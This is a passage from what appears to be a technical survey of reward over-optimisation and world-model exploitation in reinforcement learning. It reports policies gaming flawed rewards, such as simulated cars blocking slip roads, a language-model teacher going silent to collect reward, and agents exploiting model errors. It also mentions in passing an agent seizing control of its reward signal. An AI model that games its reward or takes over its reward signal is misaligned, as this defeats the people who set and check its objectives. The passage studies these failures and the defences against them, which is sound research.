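Learning to predict video raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 0.6% to 16.9% even without reinforcement learning, and imagination training added another 12.1 percentage points. Imagination training made little difference to the early milestones, which the agent already reached almost every time through imitation, but it made the agent faster, cutting the average time to the iron pickaxe in successful games from 17.0 minutes to 13.3.

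Only seven games produced a diamond, so the iron pickaxe results are better evidence of how large the improvement was. Hafner and colleagues also wrote the agent's plan, a list of 25 steps from mining ten logs to mining diamonds, and gave the agent one task at a time.

A person tested the world model separately by playing inside it, and completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model. Labelling the actions in only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video improved the model's predictions by at least 85% as much as labelling all of them. The model's memory lasted only 9.6 seconds, and the contents of the inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

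### How a policy exploits the model

A policy trained in imagination tends to choose actions whose rewards the world model overestimates. Suppose the company has only 40 recorded trips, four of them along C. There is an 18% chance that at least two of those four paid 5. If exactly two did, a world model that fits the records predicts a payment of 5 half the time, or an average of 2.5 per trip. The policy then learns to take C on every trip, earning 2.5 per trip in imagination but 1 in reality. Training on more imagined trips would only reinforce the mistake, because the same world model generates them.

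A KL penalty limits the damage. With β = 1 and the drivers as the base policy, the robot trained in the same faulty model takes C on 24% of trips and earns 1.44 per trip. Real trips along C would correct the model itself.

Over many steps, small errors can add up. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, bound the difference between a policy's real and imagined returns when each action has one fixed result:

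difference ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + ε_dyn × γ L_r (1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ L_f (1 + L_π))]

ε_rew and ε_dyn are the largest one-step errors in the predicted reward and the predicted situation, and γ is the discount. The constants L_f, L_r and L_π limit how much the next situation, the reward and the action can change when the inputs change slightly. The bound requires γ L_f (1 + L_π) to be below 1, which stops prediction errors from growing without limit. At Dreamer 4's discount of 0.997, the first term multiplies a reward error by 333, so an error of 0.01 at every step could shift the return by 3.3.

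Such bounds guarantee little in practice. The inequality held in all 525 of the paper's test cases, but the bound was typically about 65 times the actual difference. The paper's distinction between two kinds of reward error is more useful. Random errors that average to zero make policy gradients noisier but do not bias them. Training on more episodes can compensate for this noise, but it cannot remove a consistent error, such as overrating C.

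### A collapse that looked like progress

*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) gives an example of exploitation in a complicated game. Two teams of five heroes fight to destroy each other's base, and one policy controls a whole team. Kieto trained the policy only in a learned model of the game, on imagined episodes of 1,400 steps, whereas earlier agents typically imagined 15 to 20 steps. The opponent was a policy supplied with the game. The win rates here are for only one side, because no policy, including the supplied one, ever won from the other.

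With the game's own rewards and short episodes, the policy won no real games. Lengthening the episodes, adding a reward for winning and reducing the reward for experience points, which the world model overpredicted, raised the win rate to 33.7%. In further training, the policy repeatedly reached about 30 wins in 60 real games, then fell to between 0 and 8 within four to six updates.

None of Kieto's measurements inside the model gave useful warning of a collapse. During one collapse, the correlation between imagined reward and real wins was only 0.23. Real kills and deaths fell along with real wins (correlations of 0.84 and 0.82) because the policy was learning to avoid fights. The reward penalised deaths, and in the model, staying safe and collecting experience appeared to be a good way to earn reward.

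Kieto then kept retraining the world model on the policy's latest real games, removed the penalty for deaths and added a KL penalty for diverging from the best policy so far. It replaced this reference policy only when a new policy won clearly more real games. The win rate rose to 70.2% over 600 games not used to make any of these choices.

The retraining mattered because the original model was accurate on its own training games but not on the policy's games, where it predicted 1.79 times as many destroyed towers as actually fell. Retraining cut this ratio to 1.16. To compare the two models, Kieto trained the same starting policy in each, with two runs per model. The policies won 49.0% of real games after training in the original model and 58.2% after training in the retrained one.

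The model's remaining errors seem to have shaped how the policy played. Heroes died too rarely in the retrained model, by a factor of 2.4, and the policy lost 3.3 heroes for every enemy it killed. The model also missed most stuns, and the policy rarely used stuns to set up a kill. Kieto presents this link as an inference and notes that the policy played much the same way before the retraining.

The policy learned only from imagined episodes, but the project used about 46,000 real games to choose between versions and retrain the model. Kieto ran the full procedure only once, against one opponent that wins all its own games from the same side.

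### Detecting imagined futures that could not happen

A world model "hallucinates" when it generates a convincing future that the real environment would not produce. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) found three kinds of failure in a smaller model built like Dreamer 4, which they trained on 200 simulated control tasks. The tokenizer may redraw an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a familiar one. The dynamics model's prediction may not reflect the action. A long prediction may also include an impossible event, such as a ball jumping back into play after a goal.

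They measured three warning signs, none of which requires knowing the true future:

- how much a predicted frame changes when the tokenizer decodes it into an image and encodes it again
- how much the prediction still shifts during the later denoising steps
- how much predictions differ when they start from different random noise

All three had an absolute correlation of about 0.80 with the accuracy of the predicted video, after adjustment for how much movement each task normally involves. The failures were concentrated where training data were sparse.

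These results do not contradict Kieto's, because Kieto tracked rewards and game events and did not try measures like these. But Hansen and Wang tested their warning signs on held-out recordings, and optimising a policy may lead it into situations where a model is confidently wrong. Disagreement between random starts can also reflect real randomness, as it should for payments along C.

The warning signs can also guide data collection. Hansen and Wang had an agent collect 50 episodes in each of ten new tasks by seeking out situations where the first sign was high. Fine-tuning the model on these episodes raised the score of a planner that used it from 0.276 to 0.325, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning on episodes from experts or human players raised it to 0.362. Each score averages only three test episodes per task, so small differences mean little.

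Data from other tasks can also help. Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, trained world models on about two hours of expert play from each of 26 Atari games. Larger models were less accurate in some games when each game had its own model, but a single model trained on all 26 improved with size in every game. Policies trained entirely inside a world model reached a median score of 0.770, where 0 is random play and 1 is the expert's level.

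### When a more accurate model leads to a worse decision

In the example with 40 trips, the world model was wrong about C but predicted the drivers' trips almost perfectly. A cruder model could be right about C but give A and B only a 70% chance of their usual payment and a 30% chance of paying nothing.

| | True odds | Model that overrates C | Cruder model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted mean for A, B and C | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 2.5 | 0.7, 1.4, 1 |
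| Log loss on payments, per driver's trip | 0.050 | 0.069 | 0.371 |
| Route with the highest prediction | B | C | B |
| Mean payment received | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The cruder model has more than five times the log loss, but the robot that uses it earns twice as much because the model still ranks the routes correctly. The other model makes one mistake, on a route that drivers seldom took. Because the route is rare in the data, the mistake adds little to the loss, but it changes the robot's decision.

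Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. The model is trained only to maximise the probability of the recorded outcomes, while the planner uses it to maximise reward. They compared 1,000 models of a simulated cart that balances a pole. On data from expert runs, the planner tended to earn more reward with models that gave the true outcomes higher probability, but on data from the full range of situations they found no clear relationship. They also altered the last layer of one model, about 1% of its parameters, to make the planner fail. The planner's reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's predictions became slightly more accurate.

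A survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reports that a model's accuracy and the quality of the actions chosen with it are often uncorrelated. Hansen and Wang's results may be an example of this. Fine-tuning on episodes of random actions greatly improved the predicted video, but the planner's score fell from 0.276 to 0.228.

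Limited model capacity makes the mismatch worse. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* explains that a small model trained on images may use its capacity on the background, which fills most of the pixels, and fail to capture a small moving object that matters for control. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training data near the best trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best trajectory in advance.

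### Predicting only what affects value

A more radical answer is to stop predicting observations. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that a model with limited capacity should represent only what planning needs. Planners repeatedly calculate one quantity, known as a Bellman update:

average of [r + γ v(s′)]

where v is an estimate of value and the actions come from some policy. Two models are value equivalent if this average is the same in both, for a chosen set of policies and value estimates. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that such models can leave out everything unrelated to the task.

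At the junction, a model that predicts a payment of exactly 1 for every trip along C is value equivalent to the truth. Its log loss as a forecast is infinite, because C always pays either 0 or 5. But a robot that used the model to maximise mean payment would make the right choice every time.

Grimm says the principle helps explain the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games and Atari games by searching with a learned model. MuZero learns to predict rewards and values together with its dynamics, and does not have to reconstruct the screen.

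The drawback is that the model depends on the reward. Suppose the company now only wants each trip to pay something, however little. A and B are then worth 1 and C is worth 0.2. A model that stored only the mean payments of 1, 2 and 1 cannot distinguish A from C and must be retrained. If the model predicts the payments themselves, only the scoring rule has to change. Dreamer 4 predicts video for the same reason, and it used one dynamics model for all 20 of its tasks.

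### One objective for the model and the policy

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, train both parts on one objective, a lower bound on the logarithm of the real return. Let p be the real dynamics and q the learned model, and let all rewards be positive. The policy practises in the learned model, but with the reward

r̃ = (1 − γ) log r + log (p(s′ | s, a) / q(s′ | s, a)) − (1 − γ) log(1 − γ)

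The middle term penalises events that are more likely in the model than in reality. For any model and policy, the average discounted sum of r̃ in imagination never exceeds the logarithm of the expected discounted return in the real environment. A policy therefore cannot exploit the model to score above that limit.

For a single action with an uncertain payment, the bound reduces to

log (average of r under p) ≥ average under q of [log r + log (p / q)]

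Suppose route C gave a reward of 5 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 1, for a mean of 1.8. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the right side is 0.32, below log 1.8 = 0.59. The right side is largest when the model multiplies each true probability by its reward and rescales the results to sum to 1, which raises the predicted probability of a reward of 5 to 0.56. The right side then equals log 1.8.

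The best model under this objective is therefore optimistic. It implies a mean reward of 3.22, which would be misleading with ordinary rewards, but the penalty for unrealistic events cancels the exaggeration. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the optimism helps exploration, because the policy trains on reaching rewards that it would rarely encounter under accurate dynamics. The bound is generally not exact over many steps.

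In practice nobody knows p, so a third network learns to distinguish real events from generated ones. If it gives a generated event a 25% chance of being real, the penalty is log(0.25/0.75), or −1.10. The guarantee holds only if this network is perfect. The version tested on harder tasks also departs from the theory. It matched earlier methods and did better on some tasks that require exploration.

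### Reading the rules instead of learning them

Sometimes the rules of the environment are available as a program. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues gave the source code of simulated tasks to a coding agent, a language model that can write and run programs. The agent, OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-6 Astra, read the code, wrote a program to control the player and revised it after watching it play. The final program ran without the language model and received only the observations that an ordinary policy would get.

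The programs beat standard reinforcement learning without a world model on 15 of 16 tasks and usually needed far less practice. The table shows the average number of environment steps each method took to reach a set score. Dreamer 3 is the predecessor of Dreamer 4.

| Task | Standard reinforcement learning | Dreamer 3 | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key and open a door | never | 400,000 | 1,789 |
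| Find a goal in four rooms | never | 3,100,000 | 3,651 |
| Land a spacecraft, no wind | 2,133,333 | 1,100,000 | 20,316 |
| Walk on two legs | 633,333 | 2,166,667 | 529,773 |

The counts leave out the computation that the coding agent used for reading and reasoning, as well as the training of the language model.

The setup still depends on a reward. Zhang and colleagues define a "readable world model" as code that contains both the rules for what happens next and the reward function, and the agent also used scores to choose between versions of its program. The study therefore shows that a language model's reasoning can replace task-specific reinforcement learning for maximising a known reward, but not that an agent can decide what to do from the rules alone.

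Part of the advantage came from the coding agent rather than the source code. Without the code, when it had only a task description and the results of its own attempts, the agent did worse on eight of the 16 tasks, better on three and equally well on five. The code helped much more on a simulated kitchen task where the agent had to learn from recordings with few complete successes. Access to the code raised the average score on that task from 40.9 to 96.2, because the agent could look up exactly when each object counted as being in the right place.

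Reading the rules helped least on tasks that required precise movement. When the agent worked from recordings of simulated walking robots, its programs averaged 59.9, compared with 80.6 for the value-based method CQL. With a simulated robot hand, they averaged 17.4, half the score of plain behaviour cloning.

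## When the reward or the predictor is wrong

Reward training, search and imagination training all move a policy towards whatever scores well, so an error in the score can cause an error in behaviour. Suppose the company at the junction uses a learned reward model that correctly scores A as 1 and B as 2, but scores C as 3 when it is really worth 1. The table shows the reward-weighted distribution for these scores.

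| β | Share of B | Share of C | Mean score | Mean payment | KL from the drivers, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 0.300 | 0.100 | 1.50 | 1.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.362 | 0.199 | 1.76 | 1.36 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.379 | 0.343 | 2.06 | 1.38 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.268 | 0.660 | 2.59 | 1.27 | 1.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.052 | 0.946 | 2.94 | 1.05 | 2.02 |

Mild weighting helps because it moves probability from A to B as well as to C. The payment peaks near β = 1.1. Below that, C takes probability from B too, and below about β = 0.56 the robot earns less than the drivers did. The mean score rises all the way down the table, so the company could not detect the problem from the scores alone.

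### Measured over-optimisation

Researchers call this pattern over-optimisation. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its "gold" scores as the truth and trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers.

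As training or best-of-n pushed up the smaller model's score, the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), so halving b allows four times the KL divergence before the score starts to fall. Larger reward models had a smaller b. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

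Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and then favour answers that are far too long. Random noise in the scores would not explain the fall. If noise and quality are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, half of any increase in score is, on average, a real improvement, so the gold score should keep rising.

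Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that the overoptimization curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO.

More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simple model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

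gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the data, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about the rest. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of roughly 2pM draws. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37%.

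They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gain grew almost exactly as √(log M), even when noise had reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted about equally well, so slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The tests used best-of-n and reweighted samples, not reinforcement learning. The formula levels off where Gao and colleagues saw a fall, because it describes the best use of the data, not what a misled policy does.

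### Rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty limits the average departure from the base policy, so it still allows very large changes to the probabilities of very rare actions. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this can make the penalty ineffective when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

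Suppose that under the base policy, the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³. A new policy raises the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%, and otherwise behaves as before. This adds about 15 to the mean reward, with a KL divergence from the base policy of 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of a reward above a million to one in 100,000 instead also adds about 15, but with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If these extreme rewards are errors, the increase in mean reward comes from a few wrongly scored answers, and the other answers are as good as they were before.

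With an exponential tail, where the probability of a reward above t is e⁻ᵗ, the change at 1,000 would add about 10 to the mean reward, with a KL divergence of 9.9 nats. Kwa and colleagues show that when rewards are heavy-tailed, policies can achieve arbitrarily high mean reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence. The reward-weighted distribution does not exist in this case, because its normalising constant Z is infinite for every β.

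The theorem does not show that training would find such a policy, and real reward models may not have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model with the reward model Starling 7B, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so it cannot rule out rarer errors.

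A bounded reward, such as a pass-or-fail check, also avoids the problem. However, a bound can introduce its own error. If a stock-trading program's reward stops falling once losses reach a fixed amount, the program has no incentive to avoid larger losses.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, lowering β eventually raises quality without limit. This makes the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured harder to explain. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality, and give an example in which only answers of middling quality have noisy scores and all others have exact ones. Answers with very high scores are then mostly middling ones whose scores were raised by noise. The error at the junction also depends on the option being scored. It is small and bounded, but always favours the same poor route.

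### An imitator that cannot rule things out

So far we have treated the base policy as trustworthy, but in practice it is usually a network that imitates people. Suppose the drivers never use a flooded road, and an imitator trained on limited data gives that road a probability of 0.1%. A robot that always takes the road has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the imitator, even though its divergence from the drivers is infinite.

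In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that better imitation would not remove this gap. Their ideal imitator uses Solomonoff induction, which gives more weight to shorter programs. For every program that describes how the people being imitated behave, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some new event occurs and then maximises the reward. The extra bits describe the event, the reward, a search procedure and a number that the search uses.

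Both programs make the same predictions until the event happens, so data from before the event cannot distinguish them. If the longer program needs Δ extra bits, its weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the shorter one. A policy that starts to maximise reward after the event therefore diverges from the imitator by at most 0.69Δ nats over its whole lifetime. With 30 extra bits, the limit would be 21 nats. More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

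The theorem concerns an uncomputable imitator and an agent that can find near-optimal plans. It matters for safety only if achieving near-optimal reward is itself dangerous, for example because the agent could do so by taking control of the reward signal. A network that generalises differently from Solomonoff induction might assign such behaviour a much lower probability.

An experiment tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral. One copy, trained with reinforcement learning, played a teacher, and another played a student. A small classifier scored how positive the student's replies were, and that score was the teacher's reward. The teacher had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation.

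The teacher with a 20-nat budget used much of it early on to switch to empty messages. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral reward of 0.5. Once the silence had started, continuing it used very little of the budget, because Mixtral also predicted more silence. GPT-3.5 chose the original model's transcripts over the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues think real teachers fall silent in this way in fewer than one in 22,000 conversations. That share corresponds to 10 nats, so the policy was probably further from people than from the model of people. The experiment shows that a policy can change its behaviour permanently within its divergence budget, although it does not show an agent waiting for a new event, and the silence was not a clever plan. Empty messages were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget,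 so a low divergence per token does little to rule out such a change.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model gives it. If one such model gives zero probability to drivers taking the flooded road, so does the imitator. When the models disagree, the imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. As long as one of the plausible models correctly describes the people being imitated, an agent that stays close to the imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to those people. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the imitator for large models.

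### Penalising unfamiliar situations

A policy can also reach unusual states through actions that each look ordinary. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give an example in *Correlated Proxies* of a simulated insulin pump with a reward that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy at every step, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

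They therefore penalise divergence in the occupancy measure, which is the distribution of situations and actions that a policy encounters over time. They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence. For a single choice, this is

χ² = Σ π(a)² / π₀(a) − 1

A chi-squared penalty grows with the ratio of the new probability to the old one, whereas a KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of that ratio. Huang and colleagues used a similar penalty to limit the damage from overrated answers in best-of-n sampling.

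Their theorem assumes that the score and the true reward have a positive correlation r under the base policy. With σ for each one's standard deviation under that policy,

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [score gain / σ_score − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

At the junction, r is 0.49. For the policy with β = 1, the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.065 over the drivers, and the actual gain is 0.079. Maximising the right-hand side directly gives a policy that takes B on 57% of trips and C on 43%. Its mean payment is 1.57, whereas no KL-penalised policy in this example exceeds 1.38. The example suits the method because the overrated route is also the rarest.

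The next table shows the median true reward (higher is better) from Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands. For the chatbot, a larger reward model supplied the "true" reward.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
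| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin pump | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than its base policy. In the traffic task, where the score was average speed, self-driving cars blocked the slip roads so that motorway traffic could move freely. The occupancy penalty made the largest difference for the insulin pump, where the action penalty gave no improvement.

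For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are the same, because its actions do not lead to new situations. The only remaining difference is the change from KL to χ², and its gain of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between KL runs. All the results use the penalty weight that gave the most true reward, but a developer who cannot measure the true reward would not know which weight that is. Occupancy is also harder to penalise, because a second network has to estimate the divergence.

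### Quantilisation

Another approach limits how much more likely any action can become than it is under the base policy. A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed, ranks actions by score and samples from the top fraction q of the base policy's distribution. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes it as a method between imitation and optimisation. With q = 1 it copies the base policy, and as q shrinks it approaches always choosing the highest-scoring action that the base policy takes.

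When C is scored as 3, the top 40% of the drivers' trips at the junction are the 10% along C and the 30% along B. A quantiliser with q = 0.4 therefore takes C on 25% of trips and B on 75%, and earns 1.75 on average. With q = 0.1, it always takes C and earns 1.

The safety guarantee follows from the definition. An action in the top fraction has its probability divided by q, an action below it has probability zero, and an action on the boundary falls in between. So for every action,

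Q(a) ≤ π₀(a) / q

where Q is the quantiliser's policy. Let h(a) be the expected harm from action a, which is never negative and which the score may ignore completely. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up gives

Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ π₀(a) h(a)

A quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base policy. If the drivers cause a serious accident once in a million trips, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 causes at most one in 100,000 trips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) reports Taylor's proof that quantilisers are optimal among strategies with this kind of limit on expected harm.

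The limit blocks the heavy-tailed trick, which made one kind of answer ten trillion times as likely with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, because drawing n times can make an action at most n times as likely.

The bound depends on how harmful the base policy is. If that policy is an imitator, the bound uses the imitator's expected harm, not that of the people it imitates. The factor can also compound over repeated decisions. Ten separate decisions with q = 0.1 can make a harmful sequence ten billion times as likely as under the base policy, which helps explain why, as MIRI notes, ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. Quantilising whole plans keeps the factor at 10, but then the program must sample and rank complete plans.

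Carey shows that the guarantee also depends on the direction of the errors. It holds when the score can underestimate an action by only a limited amount. If errors in both directions are unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

In Carey's tests on two control tasks and a pinball game, quantilisers earned more true reward than programs that maximised a faulty score. Only one quantiliser, with q = 0.01 on a hopping-robot task, clearly beat plain imitation. On the other two tasks, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory's guarantee applied only to the pinball game, one of those two tasks, so its conditions were a poor guide to where quantilisers would beat imitation. The quantilisers were networks trained on a few hundred to a few thousand episodes, so they only approximated the policy in the theorem.

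### A base policy that is too confident

The imitator in Cohen and colleagues' argument leaves too much probability on strange actions. Real networks can also leave too little on good ones, and the penalty then prevents learning. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied this in simulated robots, whose policies output a normal distribution over motor commands. If the new policy and the base policy have the same standard deviation σ₀, the divergence between them is

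KL = (μ − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²)

where μ and μ₀ are their mean commands. For means that are 0.5 apart, this is 12.5 nats when σ₀ is 0.1 and 1,250 nats when σ₀ is 0.01. The part of the gradient that pulls the policy back towards μ₀ also grows as 1/σ₀².

A base policy should be least certain in situations that the demonstrations did not cover. But when Rudner and colleagues trained networks on expert demonstrations with the usual log loss, the predicted variance shrank towards zero away from the data. The penalty for departing from the base policy was therefore strongest where its predictions were worst.

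One experiment fixed the base policy's mean commands, which reached 60% of the best possible performance, and changed only the variance. Smaller variances made the penalty and the gradients explode, and the trained policy earned less reward or failed to learn.

Setting a minimum variance is not enough, because the penalty still does not weaken in unfamiliar situations. Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. In a task where a simulated hand opens a door, they compared different estimates of the variance while keeping the mean commands the same. The success rate was almost 100% with the Gaussian process and at most 20% with neural networks, including groups of networks. With 15,000 data points, the Gaussian process made each round of training about four times slower. Rudner and colleagues did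 not test it on language models.

### Choosing β under error

β should be larger when the reward has errors and smaller when the base policy is overconfident. Suppose the predictor at the junction gives A a probability of 90%, C 10% and B one in a million. B becomes more likely than A only when β is below 0.073. But if the reward model wrongly scores C as 3, the robot takes C on practically every trip at any such β, so no single value of β corrects both mistakes.

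Even with only one kind of error, a fixed β can be hard to set. Cohen and colleagues found that once their agent discovered a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They used a fixed KL budget instead, much as Ziegler and colleagues had adjusted β to reach a target divergence.

A KL budget is easier to control, but the right size depends on the method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. Kwa and colleagues also expect a budget to fail if errors are heavy-tailed, because a policy can fit more extreme errors within the budget by letting the quality of its other answers fall.

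According to Aouad and colleagues, the budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more nats. Their formula doesn't give the starting budget. Laidlaw and colleagues set the weight on √χ² to σ_score √(1 − r²), which is 0.59 at the junction. Estimating r requires some true rewards for the base policy's behaviour.

A developer with access to true rewards can also try several values of β and keep the best. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, so checking the true reward during training could replace tuning β. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

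At the junction, distinguishing β = 1 from β = 0.25 would take about 200 real trips at each setting, because the payments along C vary so much. Such a test would probably miss a harm that occurs once in 10,000 trips. For rare harms, a limit like the quantiliser's is more useful, because it needs only an estimate of how often the base policy causes them, which the company may already have from years of deliveries.
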